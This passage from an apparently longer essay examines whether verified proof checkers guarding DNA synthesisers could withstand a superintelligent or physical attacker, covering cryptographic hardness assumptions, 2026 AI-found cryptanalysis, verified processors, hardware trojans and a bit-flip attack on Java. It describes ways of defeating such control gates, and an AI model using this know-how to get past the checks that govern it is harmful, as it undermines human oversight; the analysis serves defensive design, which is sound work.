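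HOL Light users send a program that calls the kernel's rules one after another, rather than a finished proof as data. A gate that used Candle in the normal way would therefore run the customer's code on the same machine as the checker. Candle's theorem holds whatever that code does, but the customer could use the code to probe the timing or disturb the memory. A small fixed program that reads proofs as data and passes each step to the kernel would avoid running the customer's code. This gives a gate a good reason to use stored proofs, though Paulson may be right that they are a needless burden for a mathematician.

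With such a design, the checker could accept a false proof only if set theory were inconsistent, HOL4 had accepted a flawed proof about Candle, or the machine didn't behave as the theorem requires. The theorem assumes that the code is in memory unaltered and that the processor executes each instruction as its formal description specifies.

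## Whether cryptography resists any intelligence

A perfect proof checker would still approve a virus if someone had replaced the hazard list with an empty one. The regulator's signature on the rules file is supposed to prevent this, but a forged signature that would pass the check exists and is only hard to find, unlike a proof of a false statement, which doesn't exist.

Nobody has proved that the search must take long, for this or any other signature scheme in common use. Cryptographers prove something conditional instead.

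### What a security reduction proves

A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem X. For the regulator's signature, the argument goes:

1. Anyone who can forge a signature in a given time can solve X in not much more time.
2. Nobody can solve X that fast.
3. So nobody can forge a signature in that time.

The proof that forgery is hard if problem X is hard usually works by turning an instance of X into a public key, giving the key to the forger, and converting the resulting forgery into a solution of X. A machine could check this proof, but the hardness of X is an assumption. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that how hard such problems are remains an open question. People believe X is hard because capable people have tried for years to solve it and failed, but that is weaker evidence that a superintelligence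 would fail.

Reductions can also give numbers. The synthesiser and the regulator's server might protect their messages with AES-CBC-MAC, which uses the cipher AES and a shared secret key to compute a short tag for each message. An altered message would need a different tag. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) asks why anyone believes that an attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 message blocks can't break this method with probability above 2^-20. Part of the answer is a theorem by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway. In simplified form, the attacker's chance is at most

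A + b²/2^127,

where b is the number of blocks and A measures how well an attacker with similar resources can tell AES from a random shuffling of its inputs. With 2^50 blocks the second term is 2^-27, and no amount of intelligence can raise it. The first term is small only if AES is as good as it looks, which nobody has proved.

Several parts of a proof gate depend on such assumptions, but the proof check itself does not.

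| Part of the gate | Needs a hardness assumption? | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the statement and checking an ordinary proof | No | Nothing |
| Signature on rules and updates | Yes | Can load an empty hazard list |
| Remote attestation | Yes | Can pass off a doctored machine as genuine |
| Network messages | Usually | Can read or alter them |
| Short zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Can "prove" a false statement |

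Tegmark and Omohundro's contracts may accept zero-knowledge proofs. Most systems use short versions of these proofs, in which false statements do have proofs that the checker would accept, and the only protection is that they are hard to find. A synthesiser that accepts them gives up the advantage of formal proof in a sound system, where a false statement has no proof for even a superintelligent attacker to find.

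### The hypotheses that fell in October

Two refutations in October 2026 showed how wrong experts can be about which problems are hard. The better known one concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on for about 25 years. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables, such as "x or y or not z". Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis holds that the time needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero.

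OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the choices that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder task.

Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had refuted two more hypotheses with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. The hypotheses concerned 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Most experts thought the time needed to solve them had to grow essentially as n² and n³, respectively. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM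 improvement saves less than 2% of the work, even with no extra overhead.

No signature scheme in common use depended on any of these hypotheses, but the refutations weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have long believed it is.

P versus NP was still open in early December, according to Quanta Magazine. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the 3-SAT result doesn't settle it. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't guarantee that signatures are safe. It would show that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but a signature scheme needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to attack.

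### From 3-SAT to a cipher's key

A fast enough 3-SAT algorithm could find an AES key, because an attacker who knows a message and its encryption can write the search for the key as a 3-SAT problem. The problem has one variable for each bit of the key and one for each logic gate in a circuit that computes AES. Its conditions require every gate to work properly and the output to match the known encryption.

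AES-128 has a 128-bit key, but its circuit is much larger. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, count 160 table lookups per encryption, and expanding the key takes another 40. If each lookup needs about 100 gates, the 3-SAT problem has at least 20,000 variables. Here are two running times that would both refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, next to the obvious attack:

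| Method | Steps for N variables | Steps when N is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly subexponential 3-SAT | 2^(N/log₂ N) | 2^1400 |
| Much faster 3-SAT | 2^√N | 2^141 |
| Trying every key | does not depend on N | 2^128 |

Both 3-SAT methods are slower than trying every key. To be useful against AES, an algorithm would need an exponent below 0.64% of N at this size, and a theorem about very large N doesn't imply that.

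OpenAI's theorem does not threaten any cipher. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best proven speed is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could store a larger input. Someone may still find a practical successor.

It would matter more for a family of ciphers whose circuits stayed, say, 100 times as large as their keys. Finding a k-bit key would then take 2^o(k) steps, and designers would have to use longer keys, as they already do with RSA, an older public-key system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. RSA keys have thousands of bits because subexponential factoring methods exist. If the circuit grows as k², however, the bound becomes 2^o(k²), which can be larger than 2^k, so the theorem implies nothing even for large keys.

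An attacker can do better by using the internal structure of AES, which works in ten rounds, but the best attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key. In 2026 an AI model, working without human help, improved the best attack on a seven-round version. The earlier attack guessed nine bytes of the key. The model used the algebra behind the cipher's lookup table to build a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whatever one of those bytes is, so the new attack guesses only eight. Nasr and Carlini report that the time fell from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4. The attacker still needs encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which would take over a quadrillion years to collect at a billion a second.

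Without such structure, an attacker has to guess keys and check them, the case that Jaques (2024) analyses. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying all 2^128 keys takes about ten trillion years. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to reduce this to about 2^64 steps, but the steps must run one after another. At a million steps a second they take 585,000 years, and dividing the search among a million machines makes it only a thousand times faster. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda therefore considers AES-128 perfectly fine against quantum computers, as Ars Technica's *AES 128 is just fine in a post-quantum world* (2026) reports. Greater intelligence helps the attacker only if AES has structure that nobody has noticed.

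### Public-key schemes have done worse

The usual signature schemes need more mathematical structure than a cipher, because anyone must be able to verify a signature that only one person can produce. That structure gives attackers more to exploit. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so the US standards agency NIST has been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum schemes.

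In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a candidate scheme that let two parties agree on a secret key, for a fourth round of evaluation. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for its smallest proposed version in about an hour, using one core of an ordinary computer. The problem underlying SIKE had survived 11 years of study, even though the attack used a theorem from 1997. The security reduction remained valid, because breaking SIKE did mean solving that problem, but the problem turned out to be easy.

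A researcher working with Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview made a similar discovery in 2026, finding a much faster attack on the signature scheme HAWK. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among nine signature schemes that NIST had advanced in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It roughly halves the number of bits of security. Longer keys could have restored that security, but they would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main selling point. The designers withdrew the scheme, as Wetmore (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

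It is unclear how much intelligence this took. One researcher quoted in Live Science's *AI found a weakness* said the model had supplied the last piece of a puzzle that others were already assembling. Roberta Faux, a cryptographer at the security company Arqit, was more interested in the prospect of AI examining thousands of algorithms that few experts have had time to study. If she is right, a scheme can fail without new mathematics once someone examines it carefully.

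NIST's chosen standards have held up better. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which describes a quantum attack on NIST's key-agreement standard, ML-KEM, and its signature standard, ML-DSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even at the lowest security level. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. But Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use.

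The NSA (2026), which protects classified US systems, called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect systems in use. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies haven't published their methods, but they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid.

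The companies haven't said which schemes are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks they are 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256. The NSA tells operators to look for curves other than two larger ones, but temporarily allows RSA. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agency mentions no breakthrough in building quantum computers. Hurst found this less convincing, since the NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified a larger curve and RSA. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA hasn't described the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

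Later evidence favours Valsorda. According to an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256. Cryptographers call a scheme broken if an attack needs fewer steps than the scheme's designers promised, so the attack may still take a great deal of computation. The best published attack on P-256 needs about 2^128 steps.

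A synthesiser that verifies its rules with P-256 would then depend on a false hardness assumption. Anyone able to forge the regulator's signature could send an empty hazard list to every such machine without opening any of them. The attack would not need a bug in the checker, and the proofs customers submitted afterwards would all be valid. The NSA warns that signatures built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so some machines would need new chips.

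A manufacturer can reduce the risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers in advance, recommends combining schemes like this. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's haste because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. SIKE and HAWK were new too, which is a reason to keep an older scheme alongside the replacement. But a superintelligence might refute the hardness assumptions behind both signatures.

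### What unlimited computation cannot break

Some cryptography needs no hardness assumption. The simplest example is the one-time pad, in which two parties share a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips the message's bits wherever the string has a 1. For every possible message of that length, exactly one string would have produced the same encrypted text. All of these strings are equally likely, so the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length.

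Secret sharing protects a stored secret in a similar way. Suppose the regulator wants any two of three offices to be able to recover a secret number s, but no office to learn anything about it alone. It picks a random number r and gives office i the value s + r × i, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 11, s = 7 and r = 5, the offices get 1, 6 and 0. The first office can't rule out any value of s, since each fits some r. Together, the first and second offices can subtract their shares to get r = 5 and then find s = 7.

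These methods keep secrets, but the synthesiser mainly needs to know that its rules came from the regulator. A one-time authentication code can do this. The regulator and the machine share two random keys, r and s, each 128 bits long. The regulator divides the rules file into L blocks of 128 bits, m₁ to m_L, and computes the tag

t = s + m₁r + m₂r² + … + m_Lr^L.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field with 2^128 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and every result is 128 bits long. The machine computes the tag itself and accepts the file only if its result matches the tag it was given.

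Now suppose an attacker sees a genuine file and its tag. For each possible r, exactly one s gives that tag, so the attacker has learned nothing about r. To replace the file with a different one of the same length, with blocks m′₁ to m′_L, the attacker must also supply a tag t′. Subtracting the two equations removes s, and the forgery succeeds only if

(m′₁ − m₁)r + … + (m′_L − m_L)r^L − (t′ − t) = 0.

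Because the files differ, at least one of the brackets that multiply a power of r isn't zero. A polynomial of degree at most L then has at most L solutions. So at most L of the 2^128 equally likely values of r let the forgery through, and the chance of success is at most L/2^128. For a file of 2^10 blocks, or 16 kilobytes, this is

2^10/2^128 = 2^-118.

An attacker who tried a million forgeries a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of succeeding. Better algorithms, a quantum computer or a proof that P equals NP would not improve those odds. The claim that no intelligence can get past the mathematics is true for this part of the gate.

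### The cost of shared keys

The theorem assumes that the keys are random, secret and used only once. If the regulator tagged two different files with the same r and s, an attacker could subtract the tags and get an equation with only r unknown. The equation has at most 2^10 solutions, and an attacker who found the right one could calculate s and tag any file.

The parties can keep r as long as they use a fresh s for every message, and the bound per attempt stays the same. Each message then uses up 16 bytes of key. A synthesiser that receives new rules every day for 20 years needs about 117 kilobytes, which fits on a cheap memory chip. Private messages need more key, because a one-time pad uses up a byte of key for every byte sent.

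The larger problem is who holds the keys. A synthesiser that checks public-key signatures stores nothing secret, but one that checks authentication codes stores the same keys that the regulator uses to make tags, so anyone who reads them can write rules that the machine will accept. Someone also has to install the keys at the factory or deliver them later, and the machine has to keep track of which ones it has used, even after a power cut. If every synthesiser has its own keys, a stolen set can fool only one machine, but the regulator has to guard a copy of every set.

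This replaces a mathematical assumption with several physical ones. It may be worthwhile for two guarded buildings that exchange orders, but it is poorly suited to a synthesiser in a customer's laboratory, because the owner can try to extract the keys.

Hash-based signatures are a compromise that relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short, scrambled output. People believe it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output. In the simplest version, the regulator picks two secret random numbers for each bit of a message and publishes their hashes. To sign, it reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The synthesiser hashes the revealed numbers and checks that the results match the published hashes. Each set of numbers can safely sign only one message, but the regulator can prepare many sets in advance.

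For this, the synthesiser needs only published values that nobody can replace, not a secret. It still relies on a hardness assumption, but about a function designed, like AES, to have as little usable structure as possible. That seems safer than relying on an elliptic curve or a stored secret when an adversary may own the machine.

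## Whether a proof can reach the fabricated chip

Engineers can prove much of what Candle's theorem assumes about the processor, but several more descriptions of the machine lie between the machine code and the silicon.

| Level | What the synthesiser's refusal looks like there |
|---|---|
| Checker program | A function returns "reject" if any line of the proof breaks a rule |
| Machine code | A list of instructions ends by writing a 0 to the valve output |
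| Instruction set | A rulebook defines what each instruction does to registers and memory |
| Register-transfer level | Registers and logic carry out each instruction over several clock ticks |
| Gate netlist | A list of logic gates, and the wires between them, does the same job |
| Layout | Drawings give the shape of every transistor and wire, layer by layer |
| Finished silicon | A piece of silicon and metal holds a low voltage on the wire to the valves |

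A proof usually connects two neighbouring levels by showing that the lower description does only what the upper one allows. A finished chip is a physical object, not a description, so no proof can connect it to the layout. Engineers could in principle prove every link down to the layout, but none of the projects described here gets that far.

### VIPER, a chip sold as proved correct

Confusion about levels caused a public dispute in Britain over VIPER, a 32-bit processor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence research station, designed it. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1988), a defence minister expected critical equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s. Its sellers advertised a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

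Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, had carried out the main proofs under contract and objected to such claims. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains what she had proved. VIPER had four descriptions. The top one defined how each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers. Below it, a "major-state" model split each instruction into a sequence of events, a block model showed units such as the arithmetic unit and how they were connected, and the last description was the gate-level design.

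Cohn proved that the major-state model implements the top description. This took six months and over a million elementary steps of logic. But both models used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what that expression computed, and it would have held even if the expression gave 5 for 2 + 2.

The block model did describe arithmetic. Cohn worked out what every instruction does in that model, but didn't finish proving that the results match the top description. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for NASA, attribute this partly to limited resources and to her proof assistant's lack of a library of facts about strings of bits. Even the proof for addition needed such facts, because the top description shortens a 34-bit sum to 32 bits while the block model shortens a 33-bit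 sum.

VIPER's designers relied on simulation to check the gate-level design against the block-level design. They left some inputs unknown so that one simulation could cover several cases. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. They ran more than 6,000 such patterns but never proved that the patterns covered every case. Brock and Hunt concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER.

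The proofs also didn't cover chip resets or memory that fails to respond in time, because the top description includes neither. This would be a serious omission for a synthesiser, since its owner can reset it in the middle of a check by unplugging it.

Cohn found errors in the models that were absent from the chips. One was that the major-state model tested the previous instruction for illegal codes instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips probably didn't have these errors because the manufacturers were working from different documents. For the same reason, the proof could have missed a mistake in the manufacturers' documents.

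Like Fetzer, Cohn held that people can verify only a description of a chip, not the chip itself. She proposed saying "verified at the block level", for instance, instead of "verified". VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, largely agreed in his foreword to the NASA review. He was confident in the chip because of informal argument, simulation and tests, and wrote that "ultimately physics makes its own rules". His team paid for a second gate-level design, made independently and in a different technology, to guard against faults in the design software and the factory.

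In May 1991, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would accept responsibility for deaths caused by design errors in VIPER (Hansard, 1991). A month later he asked about its dealings with Charter Technologies, which had sold development tools for the chip. Charter had sued the ministry over the claims about VIPER, but went out of business before a court ruled. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) thought the affair revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

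### A proof checker on a verified processor

Later projects closed several of VIPER's gaps. Brock and Hunt themselves carried a proof down to the gate level for the FM9001 processor, which LSI Logic then manufactured. The processor was part of a set of verified hardware and software, but one of the project's architects called its programming languages too simple for practical use.

Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, came much closer to what a proof gate needs. They built a simple 32-bit processor called Silver and ran a proof checker on it, along with a compiler and some smaller programs. A single theorem connects each program's specification to a description of the processor in Verilog, a standard language for chip design. The theorem combines three results:

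- The compiler turns a program into machine code that behaves the same way.
- The short pieces of code that handle input and output do what the compiler expects.
- For any number k of instructions, there is a number m of clock ticks after which the circuit is in the state that the instruction set requires.

Suppose S(x, y) means that y is a correct output for the input x. The combined theorem assumes that the code and x are in memory at the start, that x is no longer than about 5 megabytes, and that the memory and other outside parts behave as modelled. Then there are an output y and a clock tick t₀ such that

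S(x, y) is true, and at every tick t ≥ t₀ the circuit has stopped and has written y.

If the program runs out of memory, the circuit may write only the beginning of y, and the designer of a gate has to allow for this. For example, a checker whose full output would be "line 1 accepted, line 2 rejected" might stop after "accepted", and the valves must not open in response.

The work also exposed a mistake in an older proof. The compiler's correctness theorem relied on assumptions about the machine that would run the code. When Lööw and his co-authors tried to prove that Silver met these assumptions, they found that some contradicted each other. No machine could meet them all, so the theorem, as written, was valid but applied to no machine. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it before then.

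Silver runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. An unverified commercial program generates the configuration. Lööw and colleagues also trust their formal model of Verilog, the FPGA, the memory chip, some connecting circuitry and a script that loads the memory from a separate Linux computer. An attacker who controlled that computer could load a different checker. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and note that simpler parts could replace the Linux computer.

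Silver takes about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. A laboratory could probably tolerate that delay when waiting for DNA, but it would be too long for a drone that needs permission to turn.

Lean has further to go. In *Question about verification of the C IR output*, Sandalo Porto (2025) asked how Lean's developers make sure that its compiled code is right, and the replies went on to discuss hardware. Chris Bailey, who wrote the nanoda checker, imagined a "bright shining future" with a verified path down to the hardware, but thought it was very far off. That seems fair for Lean, even though con-leche has since closed part of the gap. Lööw's team had already built a verified path down to Verilog in 2019, but for a smaller logic.

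### What seL4 assumes about the processor

Most verified software runs on commercial processors, whose makers don't publish such proofs. The seL4 kernel has a proof down to its machine code for some processors, so its users needn't trust the compiler there. seL4's developers still assume that the hardware works as modelled, which requires that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs within its operating conditions. They also assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of data.

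The proof assumes that only the processor writes to memory directly, or that any other device that does so behaves properly. This assumption is especially easy to violate because many network cards and disk controllers write directly to memory. In a synthesiser, a faulty or hostile network card could change a stored "reject" to "accept" before the valve controller reads it, even if the processor executes every instruction correctly. A designer can leave such devices out or verify the software that controls them.

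seL4's proof that secrets don't leak is weaker than its proof that nobody can alter data. It covers only the channels in the hardware model, and the seL4 team knows that the model leaves out timing. A synthesiser that stores an attestation key could therefore leak the key through timing despite the proof.

Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes proofs about the instruction set of Morello, an experimental Arm design that checks every memory access against an explicit permission. These proofs show that the instruction set's rules are secure, but someone must separately show that a processor follows them.

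In 2025, a team from Oxford, Cambridge and the chip organisation lowRISC did this for a related processor, CHERIoT-Ibex. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* reports that they showed the processor performs the same memory operations as its formal specification for any stream of instructions. Many hardware proofs cover only the first few dozen clock ticks, but this one has no such limit. The University of Oxford notes that the work began as an undergraduate project, which suggests that such proofs no longer need a large institute. lowRISC has adapted the proof to the ordinary Ibex processor, which is used in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* nevertheless advises against relying on any single technique.

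### Proofs that include timing

A processor can compute every result correctly and still reveal a key through the time it takes. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich developed Knox, a method that covers both correctness and timing leaks, in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (2022). They applied it to hardware security modules, small devices that keep a secret and perform a few operations with it. An attestation key would typically be stored in such a device.

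Their definition compares two situations. In the real one, an attacker sets the voltage on each input wire to 0 or 1 at every clock tick and reads the output wires. In the ideal one, the outputs come from an emulator, a program that can't see the secret and can only send ordinary requests to the specification. The device is secure if some emulator can imitate it so well that the attacker can't tell the difference, because then the device's wires reveal nothing that ordinary requests wouldn't. If the device took longer for some keys than for others, no emulator could reproduce the delays, and the proof would fail.

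This caught a subtle bug in one of the team's own devices, which releases a stored secret to anyone who enters the right PIN and allows ten wrong guesses. The device took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the counter after a right one. By cutting the power between those two times, an attacker could have prevented the device from counting wrong guesses and tried every PIN.

Knox couldn't handle the arithmetic in public-key signatures. Two years later, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues solved this problem in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*. Their method, Parfait, divides the proof into steps between five levels, from a short specification to the circuit at each clock tick. One of their devices, which signs certificates, has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware description. The proof shows that it leaks no more than a 40-line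 specification allows. The computer took 80 hours to check the hardware part. Moving the design to another processor took two hours of a developer's time and ten lines of new proof.

The processor in that device was Ibex, with two changes. The team removed a kind of reset that their tools couldn't handle, and replaced the multiplier with a simple multiplication in Verilog, which an unverified program turns into gates. So the theorem is about a slightly different Ibex from the one other people use. The method also doesn't yet work for the fast, complicated processors in laptops and servers. Knox excluded devices with true random number generators, but Zhao (2024) has extended its definition to include them.

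Both theorems model time in whole clock ticks and treat every wire as 0 or 1. They don't cover power use, electromagnetic radiation, temperature, or an attacker who puts 5 volts on an input made for 3.3. The developers left these out deliberately because they wanted to protect the device from someone who has taken over the computer it is plugged into. That scope fits an attacker who can only submit proofs or run code nearby well, but a customer who owns the synthesiser can attack the device in all the ways the theorems leave out.

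### From registers to layout

Below the register-transfer level, a commercial synthesis program translates the Verilog into gates, and another commercial program arranges the gates and wires on the chip. Manufacturers use equivalence checkers to confirm that the gates compute the same functions as the Verilog. These checks are mathematical and often very thorough, but as Lööw's team points out, they don't produce proofs that anyone can join to the theorems about higher levels of the design. Other programs check that the layout matches the list of gates and that no wires are too close together for the factory to make.

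The layout also brings in physical time. At each tick a register releases its value, which passes through some logic to the next register. With T for the time between ticks, the value arrives safely only if

t_register + t_logic + t_setup ≤ T,

where t_register is the time the first register takes to release the value, t_logic is the delay in the logic, and t_setup is how long the value must be steady before the next tick. For example, with delays of 1, 8 and 0.5 nanoseconds, the total is 9.5, which is fine if T is 10. If heat or a low supply voltage slows everything by 10%, the total becomes 10.45, and the second register may store an old value.

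This cannot happen in a register-transfer proof, which treats logic as taking no time. The proof in effect assumes that the inequality holds for every path through the chip. Engineers check the inequality with timing software, using delays measured over a range of voltages and temperatures, so the check is good evidence only within that range.

### Chips that compute wrongly by accident

Real chips depart from their specifications, sometimes because the design is wrong. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor made mistakes in division. The chip looked up digits in a table, and five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel set aside $475 million to cover the cost of the bug.

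Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong. But the bug was the same in every affected chip, so anyone who knew about it could choose numbers that triggered it every time. A register-transfer proof rules out this kind of mistake, and chip makers have long used proofs for arithmetic circuits.

Other errors affect individual chips. In 2021 engineers at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes gave wrong answers without warning. Meta's engineers found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One of these processors calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, which made a program treat files as empty and lose them. Alibaba later reported that about 3.6 in 10,000 processors were faulty.

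A faulty core can even pass a self-test. One core at Google encrypted data incorrectly but decrypted it with the matching error, so the data looked fine until another machine tried to read it. Some defects appear only after months of use or at particular temperatures, so a factory test can miss them.

If one synthesiser in 1,000 had such a defect, a fleet of 10,000 would include about ten. An attacker could send orders to all of them and look for odd replies. Most defects wouldn't help the attacker, because they would affect an instruction the checker doesn't use or turn an acceptance into a rejection. The defect rate may also be much lower for a small checking chip than for a data-centre processor with billions of transistors. Still, a correct proof about the design doesn't protect against a defect in one copy.

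### Changes hidden during manufacture

An attacker who influences manufacture can deliberately make a malicious change to the chip, known as a hardware trojan. A large added circuit takes up space and might be noticed, but researchers have shown that much smaller changes can work.

One kind of factory tampering alters the dopants, the impurities that give each part of a transistor its electrical properties. In 2013 Georg Becker and his colleagues described how a factory could change the dopants in a few transistors so that certain gates always give the same output. The wires and all visible shapes would still match the layout. They applied this to the design of an Intel random number generator and reduced the unpredictability of its output from 128 bits to 32, few enough for an attacker to guess. The altered design would still have passed its built-in self-test.

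Another kind is analogue. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan added a tiny circuit to a processor and had the chip manufactured. The circuit collects a little charge each time a particular wire switches, and the charge normally leaks away. If a program makes the wire switch often enough in a short time, the charge builds up and changes a bit that controls the program's privileges. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to make the wire switch that often.

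The Verilog doesn't describe dopants or slowly building charge, so any proof about it remains valid but doesn't apply to either chip. In a synthesiser, a trojan like the second one could open the valves after a customer submitted a particular series of invalid proofs. The attacker would need access to the factory only once and could then use every machine remotely.

### What inspection and duplication can detect

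No countermeasure catches every kind of fault, and the ones that work best against trojans do little about design bugs.

| Countermeasure | Design bug | Defect in one chip | Changed wiring | Changed dopants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register-transfer proof | Yes | No | No | No |
| Testing every chip | Sometimes | Often | Only if a test triggers it | Only if a test triggers it |
| Electron-microscope images of samples | No | No | Usually | Only with special methods |
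| Infrared images of every chip | No | No | Only large changes | No |
| Chips from several factories that must agree | Only if the designs differ | Yes | Yes, unless factories collude | Yes, unless factories collude |

Engineers can photograph a chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. In a 2023 trial by German researchers, one team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another team found 37 of them. The three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, so it makes sense to build a checker in an older technology with larger features. Ordinary images don't show dopants, though other researchers have made altered dopants visible through their effect on the microscope's signal.

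This kind of inspection destroys the chip. If a factory has altered a fraction f of its chips and engineers inspect n at random, the chance that at least one altered chip is among them is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If an attacker alters 1% of the chips, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including an altered one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance. If the attacker alters only one chip in 10,000, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000. Inspecting a sample therefore works against a change to every chip but not against a change aimed at a single customer.

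Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the owner of a suitably packaged chip can photograph its circuits from behind without damaging it. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed an inexpensive way to do this. The images show where the larger blocks are, which makes it hard to hide a big addition, but individual transistors in modern chips are too small to see. Using an FPGA makes the checker harder to target with a trojan, because the manufacturer doesn't know which part of the chip will later hold it. The configuration file that places the checker on the chip then needs protection as well.

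A buyer can also get checking chips from three factories and require all three to accept. Each chip could control its own switch, with the three switches in series on the power line to the valves, so that no shared circuit has to combine their answers. A trojan from one factory could then close only one switch. This protects against false acceptances but makes false rejections more likely, since any one faulty chip can stop an honest order. But if all three chips came from the same Verilog, one design bug could close all three switches. Kershaw gave the same warning about systems that run several VIPERs side by side.

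## Faults that make a correct checker give a wrong answer

The synthesiser's chip can compute wrongly if something disturbs it during a check, even when the proof checker is sound, nobody can forge the regulator's signature, and the factory made the chip exactly as drawn. Critics of proof gates needed cases of people doing this on purpose. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) had provided one in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, where they used a desk lamp to cause memory errors.

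### A sound type system and a 50-watt bulb

The attack targeted Java, a programming language designed to let a computer run programs from strangers. Before a Java program starts, a verifier checks its types, the labels that fix what kind of object each variable may point to. A program that passes can't touch the private data of the trusted software that shares its memory. Researchers had proved the type system sound, and a machine had checked the proof for parts of it. As with proof-carrying code, the computer checks a program once and then lets it run.

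Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that the verifier rightly accepts. It fills most of the memory with copies of one pointer, which is the address of an object, and rereads them until one has changed. A copy with a flipped bit leads to the wrong address. Nearly every address holds another copy of the pointer, so the program reads one of those where the verified code should find an object of a different type. The program then has two variables of incompatible types for the same object, which lets it take over the machine.

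In one test the program filled 467 megabytes with 422,066 objects. Each object held 249 copies of the pointer, and a flip in any of 26 bits per copy was enough. The share of single-bit errors that would succeed was therefore

(422,066 × 249 × 26) / (467 × 2^20 × 8) ≈ 0.70.

They also flipped random bits anywhere in the memory of a smaller computer, including parts the program couldn't fill. The program took over IBM's version of Java in 33% of 3,032 trials. Most of the other flips did no harm, so a real attacker could have waited for another. At most 13% caused a crash, so the chance of success before a crash was 0.33/(0.33 + 0.13), or about 71%.

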